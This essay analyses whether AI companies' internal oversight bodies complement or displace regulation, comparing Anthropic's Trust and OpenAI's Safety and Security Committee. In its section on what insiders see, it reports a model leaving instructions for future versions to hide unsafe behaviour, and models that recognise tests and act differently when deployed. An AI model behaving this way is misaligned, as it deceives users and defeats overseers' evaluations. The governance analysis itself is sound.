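# Do oversight bodies inside AI companies complement or displace outside regulation?

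## What the bodies are and what the dispute is about

An embedded oversight body is a trust, board committee or similar group that a company creates within its own governance to check its management on safety or its stated mission. Two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have prominent ones. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors and hold no financial stake in the company. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees safety and security decisions, including those on model releases.

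The dispute is over how these bodies affect outside regulation, meaning binding rules that a legislature or public agency makes and public authorities enforce. Defenders say the bodies add fast, informed oversight that regulators cannot supply. Critics say the bodies make self-governance respectable, weaken the push for binding law and give way once enough money is at stake.

### Boards, benefit corporations and trusts

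A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive and supervises the leadership, who hire and manage everyone else. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 post introducing the Trust, describes how ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, who elect them, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their duties. It adds that companies often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Nobody else holds these stockholder rights, so someone harmed by the company's product cannot vote a director out. Members of the public have been able to buy shares in Anthropic since November 2026, when it closed an initial public offering of about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), but they do so as investors, with an interest in the share price.

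A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that the legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, though he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who put profit ahead of safety.

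So benefit status widens what directors may consider but does not change who can dismiss them. A trust can change who holds that power. Trustees hold property that they must manage for somebody else's benefit or, in a purpose trust, for a stated purpose with no particular beneficiary. In Anthropic's case, the property is a special class of shares that carries votes for directors but no economic rights, so some of the votes belong to people who do not get richer when the company does. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, compares the way the trustees pick their successors to the way directors of a nonprofit hospital do.

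### Why a developer would want a check on itself

Anthropic's own explanation starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who took no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they stand to lose, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance rules serve outsiders worse as externalities grow, and it expected those of AI to be unusually large, from national security risks to economic disruption.

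The conflict is easiest to see in the timing of a release. Israel told Time that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, but that researchers can be more confident in a model's safety the longer they test it. A chief executive whose rival launches next week has a reason to cut the tests short, while trustees without shares have little or no such reason. Anthropic intended its Trust to act in rare, extreme events and to ensure that the leadership had an incentive to look carefully for catastrophic risks before hurrying to be first. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

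This is a respectable argument, but it is also the standard argument for regulation. Governments regulate polluters because the people downwind have no contract with them. Anthropic acknowledged the connection in 2023, when it said it created the Trust partly because laws and social norms had not yet caught up with AI. It remains unclear whether such a body would still add anything once the law caught up, and whether the law will catch up as quickly if legislators can see that the companies already have somebody watching. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI directors who voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to his post five days later. In an article for The Economist, quoted by Time, they applauded private efforts to guide the technology responsibly but warned that without external oversight this kind of self-regulation "will end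 up unenforceable".

### Four powers

These bodies are better compared by which of four powers they have than by their names, since a "trust" or a "committee" may be strong or weak.

The first is the power to receive information. Anthropic's trustees get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, and they can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues add that the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to its usefulness. A body without this power will probably use its other powers poorly, because it will learn of dangers no sooner than the press does.

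The next power is to advise, though management is free to reject the advice. When Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been appointed a trustee, it said the Trust advises the board and leadership on how to maximise the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks.

The power to appoint or remove directors is much stronger. Under the registration statement of October 2026, Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. But as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the prospectus does not let them dismiss the chief executive directly. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. That takes time, and the launch could happen first.

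The last power is to block a decision, so that it cannot take effect until the body agrees. A veto over the release of a model would be the clearest case. The closest power in the Trust's original terms covers only changes to the Trust itself. These normally need the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make them without it. A body needs both the power to block decisions and power over directors if it is to stop a single decision at once and also influence all decisions over time.

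Unlike the members of a trust, the members of a board committee are already directors. They share in the board's authority over the chief executive, but their colleagues may outvote them. A company can have both a trust and a committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

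### Safety teams, auditors and regulators

A safety team does much of the work of finding out what a model can do, but it reports to management, which an embedded body exists to check. The chief executive can overrule the team or cut its budget, and its leaders can protest or leave. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left OpenAI in May 2024, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but his job had given him no vote on who ran the company.

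The value of an audit depends on the auditor's distance from the company, and the rules California adopted in September 2026 specify how much distance is required. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not take on work where a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors leave after they report, whereas trustees stay and consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments to their own ranks. That closeness may help trustees understand what is happening at the company, but it may also make them slower to clash with people they see every month.

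Embedded evaluators fall somewhere between. They are staff of an outside testing organisation who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. Like an embedded body, they are there every day, but they answer to another employer and elect nobody. If a government places them there, they become an arm of outside regulation. An executive order issued by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 18 September 2026 contemplates stationing state-credentialed verifiers on site at frontier companies.

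All embedded bodies also differ from a regulator in who can enforce their terms. Morley and colleagues report that the Trust's agreement gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither is a public authority. A company's owners can also amend the document that created the body if a sufficient majority agrees, but they cannot amend a statute.

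### What would count as complementing or displacing

An embedded body complements outside regulation if it adds oversight that regulation would not supply and does not make that regulation weaker or less likely. It displaces regulation if it makes it less likely, later or weaker.

The claim that an oversight body complements regulation is false if the body never changed a decision, if a regulator with the powers it had at the time would have secured the same change just as soon, or if legislators cut back or postponed a rule because the body existed. The claim that these bodies displace regulation is false if legislators would have passed the same duties, with the same penalties and on the same date, even if no company had set one up. No one can observe what legislators would have done without these bodies, so the evidence on displacement has to be indirect. Evidence for displacement would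 include a bill that lost a clause after a company pointed to its own oversight trust, or an exemption for firms that have a safety committee. If legislators knew these bodies well and still voted for strict duties, that would be evidence against it.

The definitions combine two questions that are better kept apart, because evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on the other. The functional question is whether the body prevents harm that the law would miss. That depends on whether it learns of a danger in time and holds to its view under pressure from investors, staff and competitors. The political question is whether the body's existence changes the laws that legislators pass. Board minutes, release dates and incident records bear on the functional question, while drafts of bills, lobbying and votes bear on the political one. For example, a board's decision to postpone a launch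 is not evidence about its effect on any bill, nor does a lobbyist's praise for a trust at a hearing show that the trust is useless.

A hypothetical case shows how an oversight body can both complement and displace outside regulation. Suppose a developer's safety committee learns that a new model can break into hospital networks, and it delays the launch for two months while engineers fix the problem. No statute required the test that found the danger, so the committee has prevented harm that the law would not have. The following spring, a legislature debates a bill to make such tests compulsory for all six companies in the market. The developer's lobbyists cite the delay, legislators conclude that the industry can regulate itself, and the compulsory test becomes a recommendation. The committee's work has thus helped to weaken a bill that would have required the other five companies to test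 their models.

By the definitions above, that committee displaces regulation rather than complementing it, even though its oversight was real. Whether the public is better off depends on how dangerous the launch would have been and how many of the other five would have skipped the test. The political effect could also be the opposite, since legislators might take the committee's delay as proof that such tests are workable and write them into the bill.

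### How far the law reaches in December 2026

Binding law on frontier AI is new and uneven. The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the states have acted first. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents within 15 days and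 to publish a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, which also describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and gives the White House Accord of September 2026 as an example. By 1 December, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier developers, had not agreed on a revised text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two of the three speakers on a panel that Keith reported on a day later doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,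 2026).

The standard that embedded bodies must meet on the functional question therefore varies from place to place. The American state laws in force or about to take effect mainly require companies to publish frameworks and report incidents, which leaves a good deal of room for a body that acts before an incident. In Europe, the AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk, so a defender of embedded bodies has to show that they learn of the risk sooner or act on it faster than the Office does.

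The pending FRONTIER Act matters most for the political question. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. An outline that one of its sponsors released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies with well-regarded internal bodies may try to influence which version survives. The EU and all three states legislated after Anthropic had begun to build its Trust, which rules out the crudest form of the displacement claim, that such bodies stop legislation altogether. It remains unclear whether those laws came later, or require less, than they would have without such bodies.

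## How the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI are built

Anthropic's Trust can affect a model release only through the company's directors, whereas OpenAI's Committee can hold up a release directly. That difference largely determines how long an objection takes to have any effect and who can defeat it. Anthropic rewrote its share structure for its stock market listing in November 2026, and the new terms reduced what the trustees can do on their own.

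### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment. The short term makes it equally easy to part with a trustee who contributes little and one whom colleagues find difficult.

Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

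Only Shah remains of the five original trustees. Stein-Perlman (2024) recorded in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy work, and that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have since left, as has Cuéllar. None of the four current trustees comes from AI safety research, which was Christiano's field. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds can judge whether management has followed a careful process, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

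Anthropic has tried to keep money out of the trustees' decisions. The Trust's share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, and the company states in its filing that it designed the arrangements to minimise their exposure to its financial performance, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026. The trustees therefore have no stake in the share price, but the directors they elect, who would vote on a launch, may have one. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price of $83. A donor-advised fund (an account for charitable giving) that he set up expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million more, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

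### What the trustees learn before a launch

The trustees have a general right to ask for information and are also entitled to advance notice of certain acts. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the company's founding certificate as it stood before the listing, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The author presumes that the notice exists so that the Trust can act through its directors to prevent a step it opposes. However, transferring a model to another party differs from selling access to it, so an ordinary product launch may not trigger this notice requirement.

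Anthropic covered launches in its safety framework instead. Under an earlier version, adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the company's "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to deploy a model. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share the decision with the board and the Trust before the launch, along with the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback from staff or outside experts. This gave the trustees useful information, but only after the decision had been made, and the framework did not require anyone to wait for their reply. A company can also revise its safety framework far more easily than its founding certificate.

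### Five classes of shares

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The filing created five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes of some kind but no claim on the company's profits or assets.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their own stakes | One per share, and never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
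| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors | None |

The general vote covers almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust does not pick. The Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent of the total vote, so Anthropic can issue new Class A shares indefinitely without weakening it, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains in an account of the final prospectus. The founders can also give away nearly all their wealth and keep control, because the share is separate from that wealth. Each has pledged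 to donate 80 per cent of their equity.

Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so four founders can direct 50.1 per cent of the company's general vote. If there is no majority, the LLC's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. This will seldom happen for now, because a deadlock can occur only if a founder abstains or leaves. Each founder also has ordinary shares, which carried about 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering. If all seven vote the same way, they control roughly 61 per cent of the total.

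The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a deal lawyer who compared seven drafts of the filing, reports that the first confidential draft contained no founder share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added the founder share, Class F, without an expiry date.

The founders' majority can still end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. At least five founders would have to leave first, and the founders' majority could then last for another year and a half. After that, Class A holders would decide general votes and the Trust would keep its own appointment rights. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, Reuters reports. Companies once commonly used that arrangement against hostile takeovers, because it keeps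 a new owner from replacing the whole board at one meeting.

### Seven seats

The Trust fills three of the seven board seats directly, and stockholders fill another three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can take the seat and again before the Trust can remove them. Boston 25 News reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. The Trust therefore has less power over the board than short accounts of the listing suggest, since they usually describe it as electing a majority.

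A majority on the seven-member board takes four votes. The trustees can be sure of choosing three directors, and so can the founders, with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The seventh director must be acceptable to both sides, because the trustees can decline to nominate a candidate and the founders can withhold the committee's consent. The removal rule favours the founders, because a seventh director who starts to side with management stays in place for as long as the committee wishes.

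The older certificate was simpler. According to loops, in early October 2026 holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust elected four. The certificate did not require a committee to approve the Trust's fourth director. Going by these two accounts, the listing ended both the trustees' sole control of the deciding seat and the preferred investors' reserved seat, and the founders gained from both changes.

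Nasdaq normally requires a company's nominating committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the power to elect the board. Reuters attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board, and reports that the company is using it to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. If Reuters is right, the Trust's power legally allows an executive to sit on the committee that can refuse the Trust's candidate. The Legal 500 instead links the exemption to the founders' share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that it would be a controlled company from the first day of trading.

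The trustees had also left some of their power unused. Jay Kreps, who held a seat filled by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. In that time they were entitled to choose four of seven directors, but only three of the six in office were their choices. Under the old certificate, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

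### An objection at Anthropic, step by step

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in three weeks. The trustees read the test results and conclude that the company has not ruled out the model giving serious help with biological weapons. Management disagrees and wants to keep the launch date.

The trustees can begin by requesting further information and telling the chief executive and the board that they think the launch should wait. This takes days, and it may well be enough. A chief executive would have to think hard before launching despite a written warning from a body that his company describes to investors as a safeguard. But he could still launch, because the Trust has no veto over releases.

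The trustees then turn to the board. Two of the directors whom the Trust elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trustees can take the warning to them. But the trustees cannot tell any director how to vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the Trust cannot determine these directors' everyday decisions and has to go through the effort of removing them if it disagrees with them. Even if all three directors elected by the Trust favour a delay, they need a fourth vote. If the three directors elected by stockholders support the launch, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat is empty, the board splits three to three and the motion to delay fails, because a launch that management has approved goes ahead unless the board stops it.

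If some of their own directors refuse to help, the trustees can dismiss and replace them. The formal step could be quick because it depends on a single share. Finding suitable people willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies during a quarrel with its founders would take longer. The vacancy left by Kreps lasted more than four months in calm conditions. New directors would also need time to read the evidence before voting, and by then a launch planned for three weeks ahead would be long past. Even replacing all three would leave the trustees one vote short, and Gadinis likewise warned that they may not be able to remove a majority.

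The founders can stop the trustees at several of these points. They choose three directors and are expected to control the committee that guards the seventh seat, and one of them runs the company. The trustees can win quickly if the seventh director agrees with them. Otherwise the trustees would have to rely on persuasion or the embarrassment of a public resignation.

The Trust is better suited to slower problems. Over several years, trustees who choose their three directors well can influence which chief executive the board appoints, how much the company spends on safety research and how seriously the board takes the company's safety framework. The power to appoint directors fits Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust as a way to give the leadership the right incentives, but it is poorly suited to a sudden emergency, which the company also gave as a reason for wanting the Trust.

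### Who can change or end the Trust

From the start, a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trustees and amend the Trust. Morley and colleagues described this power as a failsafe and said the required supermajority would increase as experience accumulated and the technology grew more powerful. They also called the arrangement a modest experiment, which helps to explain why stockholders kept this power.

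Nobody outside Anthropic could tell how large the supermajority had to be, which was Stein-Perlman's central criticism in 2024. Anthropic also had not disclosed how much equity stockholders needed, or how long they had to hold it, before they could enforce the Trust's terms. The Trust might have been nearly impossible to remove, or a few large investors might have been able to abolish it within a week. Such uncertainty weakens an oversight body even if nobody ever calls a vote, because trustees who suspect they can be overruled have a reason to avoid conflict.

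The company's certificate did not settle the question. In it, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. From this, loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and noted that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might bind the Trust in its choice of directors.

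*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement to its October filing, which met the demand for disclosure. Stein-Perlman had been right to ask for these documents. For more than three years after Anthropic announced the Trust, the public could not verify how strong it was.

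The main worry still applies, though different people now hold the power. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Class E stock gives employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters, and its holders lose it if they go to work for a rival. Amazon and Google, the investors an outsider might have feared most in 2024, mostly hold Class N stock, which has no general vote.

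This is a clear improvement on the protection against outside investors that the public could verify in 2024. A cloud supplier or hedge fund that wants a faster launch cannot outvote the Trust. The Trust looks weaker as a check on Anthropic's leadership. It is meant to watch over management, but the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, now hold half of the power to override it. Employees hold the other half. Many joined because of the company's mission and might defend the trustees, but they work for the founders, and staff at a company like this usually own shares whose price depends on the next model. The founders' stakes were worth about $20 billion each at the offering price, so each would keep several billion dollars even after the promised donations.

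Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share ceases to exist or passes to someone who does not support the company's mission. In either case, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the company's charter. According to Reuters, the filing gives the purpose of such provisions as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". However, the general counsel's remarks in 2024 made clear that those provisions leave directors a good deal of freedom.

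### OpenAI's Committee

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes its directors. The Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, among its members. That September, Altman left the Committee, and OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four were already directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, they had a chair who researches the safety of AI models.

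The Committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. As part of that restructuring, OpenAI agreed to terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce. Under those terms, the Committee oversees safety and security practices in how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require added safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework.

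The Committee also gets information closer to the event than the Trust does. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its leadership would brief the Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that members would receive regular technical assessments of current and future models and reports on how models behaved after release. The 2025 terms let the chair attend all meetings of the company's board and see the safety information its directors receive. But nearly all of this information comes from the people whose work the Committee is supposed to check, so if a safety team missed a danger, its reports to the Committee would miss it too.

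The Committee's weak point is its independence. When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board, so the Committee's other three members sat on both. The terms called for at least two directors to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year, one of them the Committee's chair. As Foundation directors, the three members on both boards were supposed to supervise the company, but as company directors they had helped approve its plans, budgets and promises to investors. Halting a launch central to those plans would mean voting against their own earlier decision.

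The 2025 terms are meant to reduce this conflict. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance the two, as is standard for a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, but a director can usually find a mission-related reason to launch a product, for example that a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

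### The same objection at OpenAI

If the model with the doubtful biological results came before the Committee, again with three weeks to go, the company's leadership would brief the members on the evaluations. If Kolter and at least two colleagues decided that the safeguards were inadequate, they could order the company to strengthen them or to hold the model back until someone had done more tests. Nobody would have to persuade the company's board or find new directors. The four members already know the subject and could decide within a day or two of the briefing.

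Management could not lawfully override that order, so anyone who wanted to defeat it would have to persuade Committee members or replace them. If two members changed their minds, that would be enough to prevent a majority. A board can also normally change the membership of its own committees, and most of the Foundation's directors had already approved the company's strategy as members of the company's board. Altman sat on both boards. Replacing a member during a dispute would attract attention, and OpenAI promised the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes, so a quiet removal is unlikely. Directors would find it easier to avoid the conflict by initially choosing members who seldom object.

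The Committee could also fail because a case never reaches it. The promised briefings cover major releases, and someone at the company has to decide which releases are major. The Committee's power to halt also applies to releases, but a model that OpenAI uses only internally can do damage too. The Committee's general oversight of development should cover such a model, but its authority to order an immediate stop in that case is less clear.

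In November 2025, the public still did not know whether the Committee had ever used its strongest power. Kolter told the Associated Press that month that it could ask for a release to be delayed until the company met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Anthropic's listing puts its Trust under somewhat more scrutiny, because the company must now disclose more than it did as a private business. Gadinis expects investors' questions to draw out a lot of information, and thinks this may prove as powerful an incentive as the formal structure. But investors will mostly ask about things that affect the share price, so a private dispute over a launch that the trustees lost may never come up.

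The Committee is better able to stop a single dangerous release because it can block the release immediately. The Trust's members are less involved in the company's business and have less to lose from a delay, but they must act through directors they do not fully control.

| | The Trust (Anthropic) | The Committee (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Advice only; a delay needs four of seven directors | Can require safeguards or halt the release directly |
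| Power over directors | Elects and removes three alone; nominates a seventh, subject to the nominating committee's consent | None of its own; the Foundation's full board appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Likely time to take effect | Days if the board agrees; probably months if the trustees must replace directors | Days |
| Independence | No financial stake and no seats on the company's board; trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board; in October 2025 the other three members sat on both boards |
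| Staff and expertise | Trustees with careers in health, security, economics and physics; largely dependent on the company's information | Directors led by a machine learning researcher; largely dependent on briefings from the company's teams |
| Publicity | Trust agreement public since October 2026 | Main powers public since October 2025; the chair declined to disclose whether it had used them |
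| Who can override it | The founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Foundation's board, by changing the membership, within the commitments made to the attorneys general |

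## The case that embedded bodies add to regulation

A trust that may lack a fourth vote or a committee that relies on management's briefings can still be worth having if nobody outside the company can do the same work. Defenders of these bodies give four reasons: insiders see dangers first, a board can respond within days, a mission can include harms that no rule yet covers, and companies can try out practices that legislators later adopt. Each reason holds only if the body has access to the facts, the expertise to interpret them, the power to act and a motive to use it.

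### What insiders can see

Much of the evidence about how a model behaves appears during training and internal testing, before any customer or regulator sees the model. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Outsiders learned of this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. In an account of a 2025 joint testing exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledged that companies do a significant share of the work on alignment evaluations (tests of whether a system might take harmful actions that nobody wanted) and publish it late or never.

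Testing from outside is also getting harder. Some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that such a model, if deceptive, could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently after release. It wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings as well as read its answers. It argued that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify what companies claim about loss of control.

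This is the best supported of the four arguments, but the evidence is about what the company knows, and its trustees may know much less. Neither the Trust nor the Committee watches training runs. Jonas Schuett, a scholar of AI governance, proposed in his 2023 paper *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* that an internal audit team continually assess how the company manages risk and report directly to the board, independently of senior management. The team could also take reports from whistleblowers. A committee with such a team would have a second source of information when management's briefing was incomplete. Schuett conceded that much depends on the individuals who do the auditing, and that there was little evidence that internal audit delivers these benefits in practice.

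### Days against years

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described political institutions as slow and wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature may need more than four years to pass a law and bring it into force, while OpenAI's Committee could order a halt within a day or two of a briefing.

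Anthropic has not always presented fast internal intervention as an advantage. After OpenAI's directors abruptly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it could not, and Amodei said the company's checks and balances made such a dismissal much harder. The reassurance was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to the public that the company's trustees can step in overnight.

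Comparing a board's decision with the making of a new law also overstates the board's speed advantage. Where a regulator can already order a company to fix a model, as the European Union's AI Office can, the board's decision should be compared with the regulator's decision about that model. The speed argument is therefore strongest in the United States.

### Harms that no rule names yet

A company can start looking for a danger before anyone knows how to write a rule about it. Legislators have to describe what they are forbidding or requiring, and it is hard to describe a harm that has never happened. Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that the long-term risks of AI were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily, and suggested working on nearer risks as practice. He said Anthropic had meanwhile developed tests for early signs of the long-term risks and submitted its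 models to independent evaluators.

A body with a mission can also act on what those tests find. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. That duty does not depend on a list of prohibited acts. OpenAI's Committee can also act beyond the thresholds in the company's safety framework. If a new model proved unusually good at persuading sick people to stop taking their medicine, the Committee could hold it back even if the framework covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

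To give directors a motive for such decisions, Anthropic set out in 2023 to create "a different kind of stockholder", and a majority of the board would answer to it as well as to ordinary stockholders. But weighing an unfamiliar harm takes more expertise than checking whether a company has followed a rule, and none of the current trustees comes from AI safety research. A broad duty is also hard to enforce, because the public has no specific rule to hold trustees to if they weigh a harm badly or ignore it.

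### Practices that legislators can adopt

Legislatures can borrow ideas from companies' own practices when they regulate a new technology. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first safety framework of its kind. By the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to following similar plans, and California now requires large developers to publish one. This sequence is consistent with company practice shaping the law, but management writes and administers safety frameworks, so their success is weak evidence that trusts or board committees have the same effect.

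In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks responsible practices spread between AI companies before any law requires them. Many recruits join Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff, customers and good press pushes rivals to improve. A law could then require the practice at companies that had not adopted it.

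Legislators can learn little from practices that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic long kept the Trust's agreement private, and the Committee's chair would not say whether it had ever delayed a release. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate", so it was not then presenting the Trust as a model for law.

A practice may also lose some of its value once it becomes compulsory. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another that it intends to follow. He still supports compulsory risk reports, but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game.

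### The answer to the charge of deflection

Critics suspect that companies point to their internal bodies to keep binding law away. Anthropic answers that it has asked for binding law too. Around the Paris summit, it said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans, and it later backed state bills in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities require aircraft to pass inspections.

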